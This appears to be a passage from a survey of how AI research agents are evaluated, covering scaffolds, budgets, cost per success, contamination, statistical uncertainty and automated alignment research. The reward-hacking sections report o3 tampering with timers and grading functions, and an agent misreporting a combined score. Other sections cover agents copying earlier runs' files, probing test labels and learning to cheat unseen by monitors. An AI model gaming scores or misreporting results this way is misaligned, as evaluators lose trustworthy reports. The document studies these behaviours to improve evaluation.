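On this scale, raising a program's accuracy by 19 percentage points counts as 0.19. The most complicated strategy tied with the simplest, and the other complicated ones did worse, so complexity alone doesn't improve results. The exact order of the others is less certain, because a single privacy task accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between Autoresearch's average and OpenEvolve's. Autoresearch scored 0.575 on that task and OpenEvolve scored 0.032.

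The team's explanation is that tasks differ in how often a small change helps. Keeping each improvement works well when many changes help, but when few do, an agent needs to keep several versions, because one that isn't yet the best may lead to further improvement. The team built a seventh agent that starts like Autoresearch and branches out when it stops making progress. It scored 0.208, but on the same 18 tasks that had suggested the idea, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

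Neither the tokens nor the hours an agent used predicted how much it improved the code. Every run had 100 experiments, so an agent that used more tokens was mostly reading and writing more per experiment. A larger budget could still help if it allowed more experiments. Autoresearch found its best version at experiment 91 on average, which suggests that it would have kept improving with a longer run. The team also removed each agent's own code editor and some other parts, so the complete systems might rank differently.

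### A research agent that rewrites another agent

If strategies matter, an agent might be able to improve them. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe such a system, Weco AI's AIDE². One cycle goes like this:

1. An outer agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best one.
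2. The rewritten agent, running on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, works on a set of AI engineering tasks. It has a fixed number of dollars per task, which must cover both its tokens and the cost of running its programs.
3. The system grades the results on hidden data, and keeps the rewrite only if it beats the best agent so far.

Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of the agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In one important change, the final agent read a short summary before every step instead of rereading its full history as the original had, which made its prompts up to about 50 times smaller. On a fixed budget, the money saved can pay for more experiments.

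The system used the grade to pick the final agent, so the grade can't show whether that agent is better in general. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. The figures after ± are standard errors, which estimate how much an average would vary if the team repeated the experiment.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-tuned agent |
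|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (rating) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| Weather forecasting (gain in skill) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| Kaggle competitions (percentile) | 67.8 ± 0.6 | 72.2 ± 1.1 | 70.8 ± 0.7 |
| The 18 research tasks described above (%) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The final agent clearly beat the human-tuned agent only in the programming contests, where the human-tuned agent was no better than the stripped-down version the system started from. The final agent's lead in weather forecasting is about twice the combined standard error, with three runs per agent. On the two machine learning benchmarks, the differences are small enough to be chance, but the system matched two years of engineering in eight days, starting from a weaker agent.

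Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether an improved agent is better at improving agents, which would be needed for progress to speed itself up. One of the discovered agents did the rewriting in three runs, and the human-tuned agent did it in three others. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The team calls the result inconclusive and says a decisive test would cost too much, since each run involves grading dozens of agents on many tasks.

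Another experiment in the same paper compares improving the scaffold (the software around the model) with spending more money. In the programming contests, replacing the starting scaffold with the final one raised Gemini 3 Flash's rating by 254 points at $5 per run. Raising the budget to $20 and tripling the time limit added only 68 points. At $20, Gemini 3 Flash in the final scaffold (1,858) scored above the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 in the starting one (1,796). On the Kaggle tasks the gains were smaller, and Fable 5 did about as well with either scaffold.

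### More tokens, attempts and hours

The most systematic study of budgets is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It gave models from ten to a thousand times more tokens than evaluators usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the limit rose from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million. When a model's working memory filled up, the software replaced the earlier steps with a summary. Models could submit many answers. In one condition they were told whether each one was correct, and in the other they had to judge for themselves.

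Larger budgets substantially raised scores on several tests, including difficult mathematics and hacking tasks, and newer models scored higher than older ones at large budgets. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate the progress from one generation to the next.

Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark. Splitting the budget among several parallel attempts helped most on questions that need no tools and least on tasks where the model works in a computer environment and builds on its earlier steps. Machine learning research resembles the latter, but none of the seven benchmarks tested it. Where models were told whether they were right, the results apply only to work with a reliable check, such as a training program's score.

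Run length can also change which agent is ahead. When Chen and colleagues tracked scores on MLE-bench Lite over 24 hours, Codex and AIDE improved fastest in the first few hours. AiScientist started slowly, probably because it was planning, and would have ranked last if the runs had stopped early, but it kept improving after the others had levelled off.

Beyond a certain point, spending more improves results only a little. On *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, Codex with GPT-5 scored 41.9 and cost $2.21. Claude Code scored 46.7 but cost $12.67, more than five times as much.

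### What a success costs

To compare a cheap agent that often fails with an expensive one that rarely does, an evaluator can work out the average cost of one success:

cost per success = (model cost + computing cost + human checking) / success rate.

The division accounts for failures. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time needs five attempts on average, and someone pays for all five. For a person, pay takes the place of model cost. Suppose the researcher wants a working improvement to her image classifier and can use an agent or hire an expert:

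| | Agent | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Model use or pay, per attempt | $40 | $800 |
| Checking, per attempt | $30 | None |
| Success rate | 20% | 80% |
| Cost per success | $70 / 0.2 = $350 | $800 / 0.8 = $1,000 |
| Cost per success with $300 of processor time per attempt | $370 / 0.2 = $1,850 | $1,100 / 0.8 = $1,375 |

When processor time costs little, each success costs about a third as much with the agent as with the expert. Each dollar of processor time per attempt adds $5 to the cost of an agent's success and $1.25 to the cost of an expert's, because the agent fails more often. The two cost the same per success when each attempt uses about $173 of processor time. At $300 per attempt, the agent would be cheaper if its success rate rose from 20% to 27%.

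The formula holds only if a failed attempt doesn't make the next one more likely to fail. But agents often fail every time on one task and succeed every time on another, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks. If the agent can't build the classifier, five attempts waste $350. A safer plan is to try the agent once and hire the expert if it fails. That costs $70 + 0.8 × $1,000 = $870 on average, only 13% less than going straight to the expert. With the $300 of processor time, it costs $1,470, more than the expert alone.

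*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) introduced a version of this measure, with a human expert's cost as the reference point. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) adds the cost of human checking and a limit on how often a user will try again. Leaving out the cost of checking can make a weak agent seem cheaper than it is. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), the most accurate of four agents passed 76.7% of coding tasks at $0.68 per pass, and the least accurate passed 65.7% at $0.16. If a person also has to check every attempt, the more accurate agent becomes cheaper per pass once each check costs more than about $2.40, or about one minute of an engineer's time at $150 an hour.

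The value placed on people's time can therefore change the result. *EULER* (2026), a study of a system for mathematical discovery, counts the hours people spend preparing and reviewing each problem. With experts' time valued at $100 an hour, a verified result from the system cost 3% more than one from a simpler search. At $400 an hour, it cost 21% more. These figures leave out the 552 hours spent developing the system, worth about $110,000 at the study's standard rate of $200 an hour. Whether the system was worth building would depend on how many problems it was used for.

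### Equal hours, equal dollars or equal processor time

RE-Bench gives people and agents equal hours. This suits someone with a deadline, but it doesn't account for how much processor time each side uses. Suppose an expert can set up four experiments in a day and an agent can set up 40, and each experiment takes two hours on one processor. The expert then uses eight processor hours and the agent uses 80. The agent may win because it tried ten times as many ideas, even if its ideas are worse on average.

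For someone with a fixed grant, the right comparison is at equal total spending on pay, tokens and processors. Srikanth and colleagues compared their agents this way in the programming contests. The result can go out of date quickly because prices change. It also depends on who is paying, since a company that runs its own model doesn't pay the price it charges customers.

With equal processor time, the expert and the agent in the example would each get eight processor hours, enough for four experiments. The agent's speed would no longer help, and it would win only by choosing better experiments. AI companies face this situation when they have more ideas than processors to test them on. The 100 experiments per run in *FML-bench* are a rough version of the same rule, though one experiment can take much longer than another. A strict version would also count the processors that run the agent's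 own model.

An agent that costs little to run may still use a lot of processor time. In *rTaste* (2026), agents proposed small experiments that other agents carried out. The cost of proposing experiments varied about a hundredfold between models, from the small GPT-6 Luna to Claude Fable 5.1, but the cost of carrying them out varied only about twofold. Experiments proposed by Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 needed more than twice as much processor time as those proposed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Adding more agents didn't help, as single agents produced 13 sound, valuable and new experiments per $100 and teams produced 11.

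### Published costs of agents and people

Processor time can cost as much as model use. Garikaparthi and colleagues estimate that one full run of ResearchGym costs about $300 in model use and $360 in processor time. On larger projects, people's time may cost more than either. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that did research for about ten weeks, using around 2,400 processor hours. While it was active, a researcher spent one to two hours a day watching for failures, or at most 140 hours in total. If the researcher's time cost $150 an hour and the processors cost $2 an hour, the supervision would cost up to $21,000 and the processors about $5,000. The researchers do not claim that the agent was cheaper than a person.

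Direct comparisons with people's pay are easier to find outside machine learning research, and agents look much cheaper in them. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people in various occupations charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents cost $0.94 or $2.39 depending on the model. In *Buildrix* (2026), engineers reported spending 8 to 160 hours on each of eight building-engineering tasks, while agents took nine minutes and cost $0.58 per run on average. The engineers succeeded every time and the agents in 79% of runs, so each agent success cost about $0.73 before anyone checked it. The engineers' hours include understanding the problem and checking the answer, and a company that used the agent would still have to pay someone to check its answers.

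These costs are from one moment and may not stay low as agents take on longer tasks. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asked whether the growth in METR's time horizons depends on growing spending. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, he found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the most capable agents is rising exponentially. Redwood disagrees, having compared agents' costs with people's on METR's tasks and found that the ratio at each model's 50% horizon had not risen from one leading model to the next. Even when spending was capped at 1/32 of the human cost, or $37.50 for a task that takes an engineer eight hours at $150 an hour, the horizon doubled about every three months.

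## When can a score be trusted?

A score can mislead even when the agent had a good scaffold and a sensible budget. The model may have read the answers during training, the agent may have tampered with the scoring program, or luck may have affected the result. The first two usually make a score too high. Luck can raise or lower it, and matters most when a test has only a few tasks.

### Answers the model has already read

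After a Kaggle competition ends, the winners often explain their methods on the site's forum, and other entrants publish working code. Research papers are also online, often with code on GitHub. AI developers collect much of their training text from the web, so a model may have been trained on all of this, and even on the test data. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues gave the base version of GPT-4 the first few rows of a beginners' Kaggle data set about the Titanic's passengers, and the model reproduced several more rows from memory.

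An agent with web access can also look up an answer during the test. Evaluators can catch this by checking what the agent did. MLE-bench uses a language model to search the agent's logs for broken rules and a plagiarism detector to compare its code with the top 50 public notebooks for the same competition. Chan and colleagues disqualify and review any attempt that is more than 60% similar to one of these notebooks. The agent must also train a program that makes the predictions, so it can't type in labels it remembers. Chan and colleagues found no plagiarism in the submissions that won medals and no rule-breaking in the logs.

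Starace and colleagues block a list of websites for each PaperBench paper. They search the logs for those addresses and have people review any matches, which is how they caught the ten runs they set to zero. This method can't catch an agent that finds the same code at an unlisted address. ResearchGym limits web searches by date, which prevents some of these cases.

None of these checks can detect an agent that has memorized a winning strategy and writes its own code for it. Chan and colleagues tested for this in two ways. First, they measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition. A language model predicts text one piece at a time and tends to give a higher probability to text from its training data, so they averaged these probabilities over the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which the winners had usually written. GPT-4o did no better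 on the more familiar competitions.

Second, they rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to remove Kaggle's name, the competition's name and other clues, and ran GPT-4o ten times on the new versions. It won medals in 8.4% of attempts, compared with 8.5% with the original descriptions. The standard errors were 1.0 and 0.6 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about −2.2 to +2.4 points. The experiment therefore can't rule out that GPT-4o won more than a quarter of its medals by recognising the competitions. The agent also still had the original data, which a model might recognise without the name. Chan and colleagues don't guarantee that the result holds for later models, whose training data may include more material on the same 75 competitions.

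Another check compares a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cut-off, the date when its training data ends. Suppose a model solves 60% of the older tasks and 40% of the newer ones. The gap could come from contamination or from the newer tasks being harder. The evaluator can separate the two by testing a second model whose training data ends before either group of tasks appeared. If that model solves 30% of the older tasks and 25% of the newer ones, difficulty accounts for about five points of the gap, and contamination may account for the other 15. This works only if the second model can solve a fair number of the tasks, which Claude 2 could not do on SWE-bench.

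Evaluators can also choose tasks that the model is unlikely to have seen. For ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers that conferences had highlighted in 2025, probably after the models' cut-offs. After removing each chosen paper's method, they checked that no hint of it remained in the code. Zhang and colleagues note that the winners of academic competitions, which supply the tasks for MLRC-Bench, often publish a report but not their code. This lowers the risk that a model has seen the solution, but a model can still learn the method from the report. They plan to keep adding new competitions because today's tasks won't be new to next year's models.

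The unpublished questions that Kirgis and colleagues used are the safest, but evaluators can't reuse them for long. One of the two papers is already public, so a model trained from now on could have read the answer.

We know much more about how contamination can happen than about how much it raises scores. OpenAI showed that several models could recite parts of SWE-bench Verified, but did not show how much this raised their scores. Chan and colleagues' comparison of descriptions estimates the effect on a machine learning test, but only for one model from 2024.

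### Agents that tamper with the scoring

Reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method, doesn't require knowing the answers. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 did this on research engineering tasks. When the task was to make a program faster, o3 sometimes interfered with the timer. In other runs, it found the correct answer already computed by the scoring program and submitted that, or replaced the grading function with one that always gave full marks.

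The rates varied widely between tasks, according to the table in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*:

| RE-Bench problem | Runs | Runs with reward hacking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimise LLM Foundry | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Scaffold for Rust programming contests | 28 | 12 | 43% |
| Optimise a Kernel (a small, speed-critical program) | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| All other problems counted | 55 | None found | 0% |
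| Total | 128 | 39 | 30% |

On HCAST, METR's larger collection of software tasks, the rate was only 0.7%. METR suggests that this is because agents in RE-Bench can see the whole scoring function, which makes it easier to bypass and may give them the idea. RE-Bench tasks are also harder, and METR used a different scaffold for them.

METR may have missed some cases of cheating. On RE-Bench, it inspected runs with unusually high scores, then read every run on the three problems where it had found cheating. On HCAST, where scores can't exceed 1, it had a language model flag suspicious runs for people to review. METR compared the two methods on an older set of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs. The language model found four cases and the high-score method found three, with two in common. Since the high-score method caught two of the language model's four cases, it may catch about half of all cases. That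 would mean there were about six in total, including one that neither method found. This estimate is based on very few cases and assumes that the methods miss cases independently.

It isn't always clear what counts as cheating. On the Rust problem, o3 often searched for leaked answers, though none existed. METR counted this as reward hacking, although the search couldn't have raised the score. METR left out another RE-Bench problem because it couldn't tell whether models were deliberately breaking a rule or had forgotten it. Even an agent that edits a scoring program may be doing something useful. Srikanth and colleagues found that one of their agents had repaired a faulty scorer that abandoned every test case whenever one failed.

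Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of o3's cheating. METR showed o3 one of its own plans for cheating and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week course project, o3 cheated in all ten runs on the training-speed task, but in only three of ten with an added instruction that described the situation more fully. That drop is too large to be chance, but the figures depend on a language model's judgement of which runs counted as cheating.

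People rarely cheat this way. METR knew of only one similar case among its human participants, who earned more for higher scores. But people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally sees.

### Cheating since 2025

Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking differently in their self-improved research agents. Each agent had to speed up a small program, and the team then put the result into a full training run to see whether the speed-up survived. By this measure, the starting agent cheated in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32%, and an agent that engineers had built by hand in 39%. The final agent cheated in nine fewer cases than the starting agent, but only three fewer than the human-built one. These rates aren't comparable with METR's, since a speed-up can vanish in a full training run without any tampering.

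Garikaparthi and colleagues used an agent to audit other agents' logs and file changes. During early trials, one agent running on Claude Code couldn't generate the data it needed, so it searched the computer for files from previous runs and copied them. On a task about matching pictures with text, another agent trained two versions of its program, one good at finding text for a picture and the other at finding pictures for a text. It reported the best score from each as though one program had achieved both, but each version scored 0.1% on the task the other was good at. The team isolated the runs to prevent copying and threw out the combined result.

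Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, which they defined as hiding or misrepresenting results, in the agents' work on unpublished questions. Some of their collaborators thought that settling early for a negative result came close to reward hacking. Five runs are weak evidence that cheating is rare in open-ended research, but it makes sense that agents cheat less when there is no scoring program to exploit.

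A fall in the measured rate of cheating may not mean that agents cheat less. METR warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't see. In 2025, o3 usually described its tricks openly, which made them easier to find.

### What to do with a cheated run

Once an evaluator has found the cheating, she has to decide how to count it. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts, of which eight succeed honestly, four succeed by cheating and eight fail:

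| How the evaluator counts the four cheated runs | Score |
|---|---|
| As successes | 12 of 20, or 60% |
| As failures | 8 of 20, or 40% |
| Leaves them out | 8 of 16, or 50% |

Counting cheating runs as failures shows what a user would have received. Counting them as successes gives an upper limit on what the agent could have done honestly, because it assumes the agent could have solved every task it cheated on. Leaving them out assumes the agent would have succeeded on those tasks as often as on the rest, which is too generous if agents cheat mostly when a task is hard. Leaving them out can also mean there is nothing to score, as with o3's 21 runs on Optimise LLM Foundry. METR's policy is to exclude successful cheating from the scores it reports. Its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differ widely because of how each one treats cheating runs.

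An average score also depends on how missing results are counted. In ResearchGym, Claude Code reached 98.5% of the published result on one paper and 21.7% on another. It had no valid result on the other three, in one case because Garikaparthi and colleagues had thrown out the combined score. They counted missing results as zero, which gives an average of 24%. The average of the two valid results is 60%.

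Undetected cheating distorts a score most when evaluators keep only the best attempt. If 5% of an agent's runs contain an undetected cheat with a very high score, the best of 16 runs will be a cheated one 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶). The average of the same runs would change much less.

### Seven successes on 20 tasks

Long research tasks are expensive, so tests of research ability tend to be small. One pass through MLE-bench takes 1,800 hours of processor time, and o1-preview used about 127.5 million input tokens per pass. ResearchGym has five papers, RE-Bench has seven problems, and Kirgis and colleagues used two questions.

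Suppose an agent solves 7 of 20 tasks, or 35%. If the 20 are a random sample of similar tasks, the agent's success rate on all such tasks could be quite different. A common way to estimate the range is the 95% Wilson interval, which for *s* successes in *n* tasks, with *p* = *s*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, runs from

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

to the same expression with a plus sign before the square root. With 7 successes in 20, this gives about 18% to 57%. An evaluator who calculated such intervals for many tests would capture the true rate about 95% of the time. The agent might solve fewer than one in five tasks of this kind or more than half of them. Making the interval half as wide would take about 80 tasks.

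If a second agent solves 11 of the 20 tasks, or 55%, its interval is 34% to 74%, which overlaps heavily with the first agent's. When both agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can learn more by looking only at the tasks where their results differ. Suppose the second agent solved everything the first one did and four more. If the agents were equally good, each of those four tasks would be like a coin toss, and all four would favour the same agent one time in eight. The second agent is probably better, but the evidence isn't strong.

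### Running the same tasks again

Evaluators often repeat each task several times to get more data. Seven tasks with five runs each make 35 results, but they aren't 35 independent results, because an agent that solves a task once is likely to solve it again. Statisticians call this clustering. The number of independent results they are worth, the effective sample size, is

*n* = *mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

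where *m* is the number of tasks, *k* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the correlation between runs on the same task. At *ρ* = 0, every run is new information, and at *ρ* = 1, the repeats add nothing. With seven tasks, five runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 35 runs are worth 35 / 3, or about 12.

If 20 of the 35 runs succeed (57%), treating the runs as independent gives an interval of 41% to 72%, while an effective sample size of 12 gives 31% to 80%. More runs on the same seven tasks would barely help, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 14 independent results. An evaluator who can do 40 runs would learn more about general ability from 40 tasks run once each than from eight tasks run five times each, which are equivalent to about 13 independent results.

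A correlation of 0.5 between repeated attempts at the same task is realistic. GPT-5 always solved about a third of METR's two-hour tasks and never solved another third. If it succeeded half the time on the rest, the correlation would be about two-thirds.

Whether clustering matters depends on what the score is for. An evaluator who only wants to know how well an agent does on these seven problems can count every run. If she wants to predict how it would do on other problems, she needs the smaller number. Developers who quote a RE-Bench score as a sign of research ability are making such a prediction.

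### Differences between runs

Even on the same task, results can vary enormously. Researchers often call repeated runs "seeds", after the number that starts a computer's random choices. ResearchGym's GPT-5 agent had three runs on each paper, and its results on three of the papers were:

| Paper's subject | Average of three runs ± standard deviation | Best of three | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
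| Learning new categories (accuracy, %) | 30.8 ± 37.4 | 80.4 | 86.8 |
| Training a simulated robot (total reward) | 580 ± 585 | 1,407 | 3,395 |
| Processing text about materials (F1 score, %) | 14.0 ± 24.2 | 41.9 | 84.4 |

In the first two rows, the standard deviation is larger than the average. In the last row, two of the three runs produced no valid result and counted as zero, so the average is a third of the best run. Averaged over all five papers, the agent reached 39% of the published result in a typical run and 76% in its best run. Someone who read only the best-run figure would think the agent was nearly twice as good as it usually is. Garikaparthi and colleagues report both figures and attribute the difference to unreliability.

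Running one agent many times on the same tasks is the best way to measure this variation. Chan and colleagues ran o1-preview through MLE-bench 16 times and reported a standard error of 1.1 points. Multiplying that by the square root of the number of runs gives a standard deviation of about 4.4 points between runs. A single run could easily have given a medal rate of 10% or 25% instead of the average of 16.9%. If two systems with similar medal rates had three runs each, their averages would need to differ by about seven points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

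Extra attempts can hide the difference between a weak model and a strong one. In the same tests, GPT-4o won a medal in 17.0% of competitions with six attempts at each, matching o1-preview with one attempt.

Results also vary between runs of systems that improve themselves. Srikanth and colleagues' best-known run made seven accepted improvements to its research agent, but two other complete runs of the same procedure made two and four. They note that both a research agent's results and the grades for those results vary by chance. If a useless change gets a lucky grade, every later change builds on it.

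Some scoring rules make random variation look like progress. *FML-bench* counts any result below the starting program's score as zero improvement. Suppose an agent makes a change that has no real effect, and random variation raises the test score by two points half the time and lowers it by two points the other half. The true average gain is zero, but the recorded average is one point. The benchmark limits this by choosing the agent's final program on validation data and scoring it once on a hidden test set. It also reports how often each agent beats each of the others, so that one task with a huge improvement can't decide the ranking. By that measure, its top two agents were also almost level, at 58.5% and 57.4%.

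### Uncertain humans and uncertain judges

A human baseline also has a margin of error. In Wijk and colleagues' study, 17 of the 71 expert attempts (24%) matched or beat the reference solution, with a Wilson interval of about 15% to 35%. At a rate of 24%, the best of four independent attempts would have about a 67% chance of reaching the reference solution, but the interval allows anything from 49% to 82%. Clustering widens the range further because the 71 attempts cover only seven problems. A claim that an agent is "1.3 times as good as the experts" is subject to both this uncertainty and the uncertainty in the agent's own score.

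PaperBench's human baseline is shakier, since it rests on only three papers. A different group of volunteers could have changed it by many points.

An LLM judge adds errors of another kind. When Starace and colleagues compared several models as the judge, agreement with human markers ranged from 63% of requirements with GPT-4o mini to 84% with o1, so a change of judge alone can change a score. Even random errors don't cancel out when a submission fails most of the requirements. Suppose a judge is right 83% of the time, whether a requirement was met or not. A submission that truly meets 10% of the requirements would score

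0.10 × 83% + 0.90 × 17% = 23.6%,

because there are nine times as many chances to pass something wrongly as to fail something wrongly. The real judge can't be that lenient with poor work, since four of the six models in the main PaperBench experiment averaged 6% or less. But the example shows why a single agreement figure is not enough. Evaluators should report how often the judge wrongly passes work and how often it wrongly fails it.

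### What a report has to disclose

Chan and colleagues ask anyone who publishes an MLE-bench score to state the model, the scaffold, the hardware, the running time, whether the agent had internet access, and whether its prompts included any solutions to the competitions. These details can affect how a comparison should be interpreted. In ResearchGym, for example, Codex and Claude Code had up to 24 hours and $20 per task by default, twice what the GPT-5 agent had in its main runs. Part of their lead in completed sub-tasks may come from the larger budget.

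To judge a score, readers need to know the number of tasks, the number of runs per task, and whether the score is an average or the best of several attempts. They also need a margin of error that allows for clustering, and an explanation of how the evaluators checked for cheating and handled failed or cheated runs. If the score depends on a comparison with people, readers need to know how many people took part, how the evaluators chose them and how much time they had. If an LLM graded the work, readers need to know which model it was and how often it made each kind of mistake.

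With those details, the researcher could replace "the agent scored 35%" with "The agent solved 7 of 20 tasks (35%, 95% interval 18% to 57%), with one 24-hour run per task and no web access. Two other runs passed by altering the scoring program, and we counted them as failures. All 20 tasks were public before the model's training cut-off." A reader who disagrees with counting those two runs as failures could work out that the score would otherwise be 45%.

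Outsiders can check such a statement only if they can see the runs. METR has published many transcripts of its agents' attempts, and Garikaparthi and colleagues released theirs. But a published transcript can contain a working solution that later models may train on. Kirgis and colleagues are holding back one agent's paper and detailed logs because the human study behind the question is still unpublished. Evaluators who want both scrutiny and uncontaminated tasks can publish the runs for some tasks and keep the rest private, or release everything once they stop using the test.

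## How good are AI systems at alignment and safety research?

Part of safety research can't be scored, even if evaluators repair faulty scoring programs or add more tasks. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. One of the simpler problems they study is sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with users who are wrong. A researcher can measure it by asking the chatbot a thousand questions, stating a wrong opinion with each one, and counting how often the chatbot agrees. She can't make this count for a model that knows far more than she does, because she can't tell which of its answers are true.

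Evaluators measure this work separately for that reason, and also because it may improve more slowly than other AI research. If agents became much better at making models more capable but only slightly better at making them safe, developers would have stronger models without much better ways to check them.

### A weak model teaching a stronger one

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers study a small version of this problem by using a weak model in place of the people. The weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The aim is to get the stronger model as close as possible to the level it would have reached with correct labels.

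In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. As in MLRC-Bench, the score is the share of a gap closed. A score of 0 matches the weak model's accuracy, and a score of 1 matches the accuracy the strong model reaches with correct labels.

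Two members of the team spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in processors and model use, or $22 per hour.

The comparison gave the agents several advantages. The two people worked for about 112 hours, assuming eight-hour days. They tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for the test data as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Some changed one prediction at a time to see whether the score rose, which reveals the correct label. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the agents were allowed about ten over several hundred hours of work.

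One of the agents' simpler methods scored 0.68. It trained the strong model first on the half of the examples that the weak model was most confident about, and then on all of them. The people had tuned a similar method that trained on confident labels, but none of their methods scored above 0.23. Either the details matter a great deal or the unlimited submissions inflated the agents' score.

Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on checking mathematical answers and computer code, retuning the settings but leaving the methods unchanged. The best one worked on both tasks, and the other worked on mathematics but failed on code. The team then tried another of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The team suspects that its set-up was the problem but has not shown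 that a better one would work.

People also gave each agent a different research direction. Agents without one converged on a few approaches and improved more slowly. Anthropic describes setting the direction as the only meaningful role that people played, though people also chose the problem and designed the score.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In March 2026, agents reduced some safety failures, including sycophancy and political bias, by retraining models (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, *A3*). A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), followed in August and covered ten failures: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking, concealing uncertainty, obeying harmful requests in disguise (jailbreaks), and obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection).

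For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score. It could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model. The team checked success in five ways:

1. Each failure had three to five public tests, and the score was the average share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed. The average was a geometric mean, as in MLS-Bench, so a method had to improve every test.
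2. The team rejected methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, school mathematics or the ability to follow instructions.
3. The retrained model took a further safety test that the agents had never heard of.
4. Petri, an automated auditing tool, held conversations with the model to draw out the bad behaviour.
5. The team applied the same training method to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures. The gains carried over to the larger models, and Petri measured less bad behaviour in almost every comparison. However, the check on general abilities was loose, because the instruction-following test had too few questions to rule out a method unless its score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on that test fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and a developer might not accept such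 a drop even if the model lies less.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared the agents' methods with 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. The team turned each idea into a program and trained the model with it three times. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%.

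Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't call this a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A researcher could have learned that their idea failed from a single trial run. The team reported the best of the agents' roughly 150 scored methods per failure, which makes the agents' result look better than it is. There were only about four human ideas per failure. The team also accepts that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than its volunteers.

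The paper argues that the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. Part of the argument is that an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while a researcher cost $150.

The team also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. This seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong study, where directions from people helped. The August agents all began by surveying earlier research, which may have given them enough ideas already.

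In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This setup is closer to what AI companies do, but Petri both guided the search and produced the final score, so the 65% has no independent check.

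### Finding a planted fault

Somebody has to notice a failure before a model can be retrained to fix it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can find such failures. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one of 14 bad habits, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each habit using either conversations that show it or documents that describe it. They then used one of two kinds of training to stop each model from admitting to its habit, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

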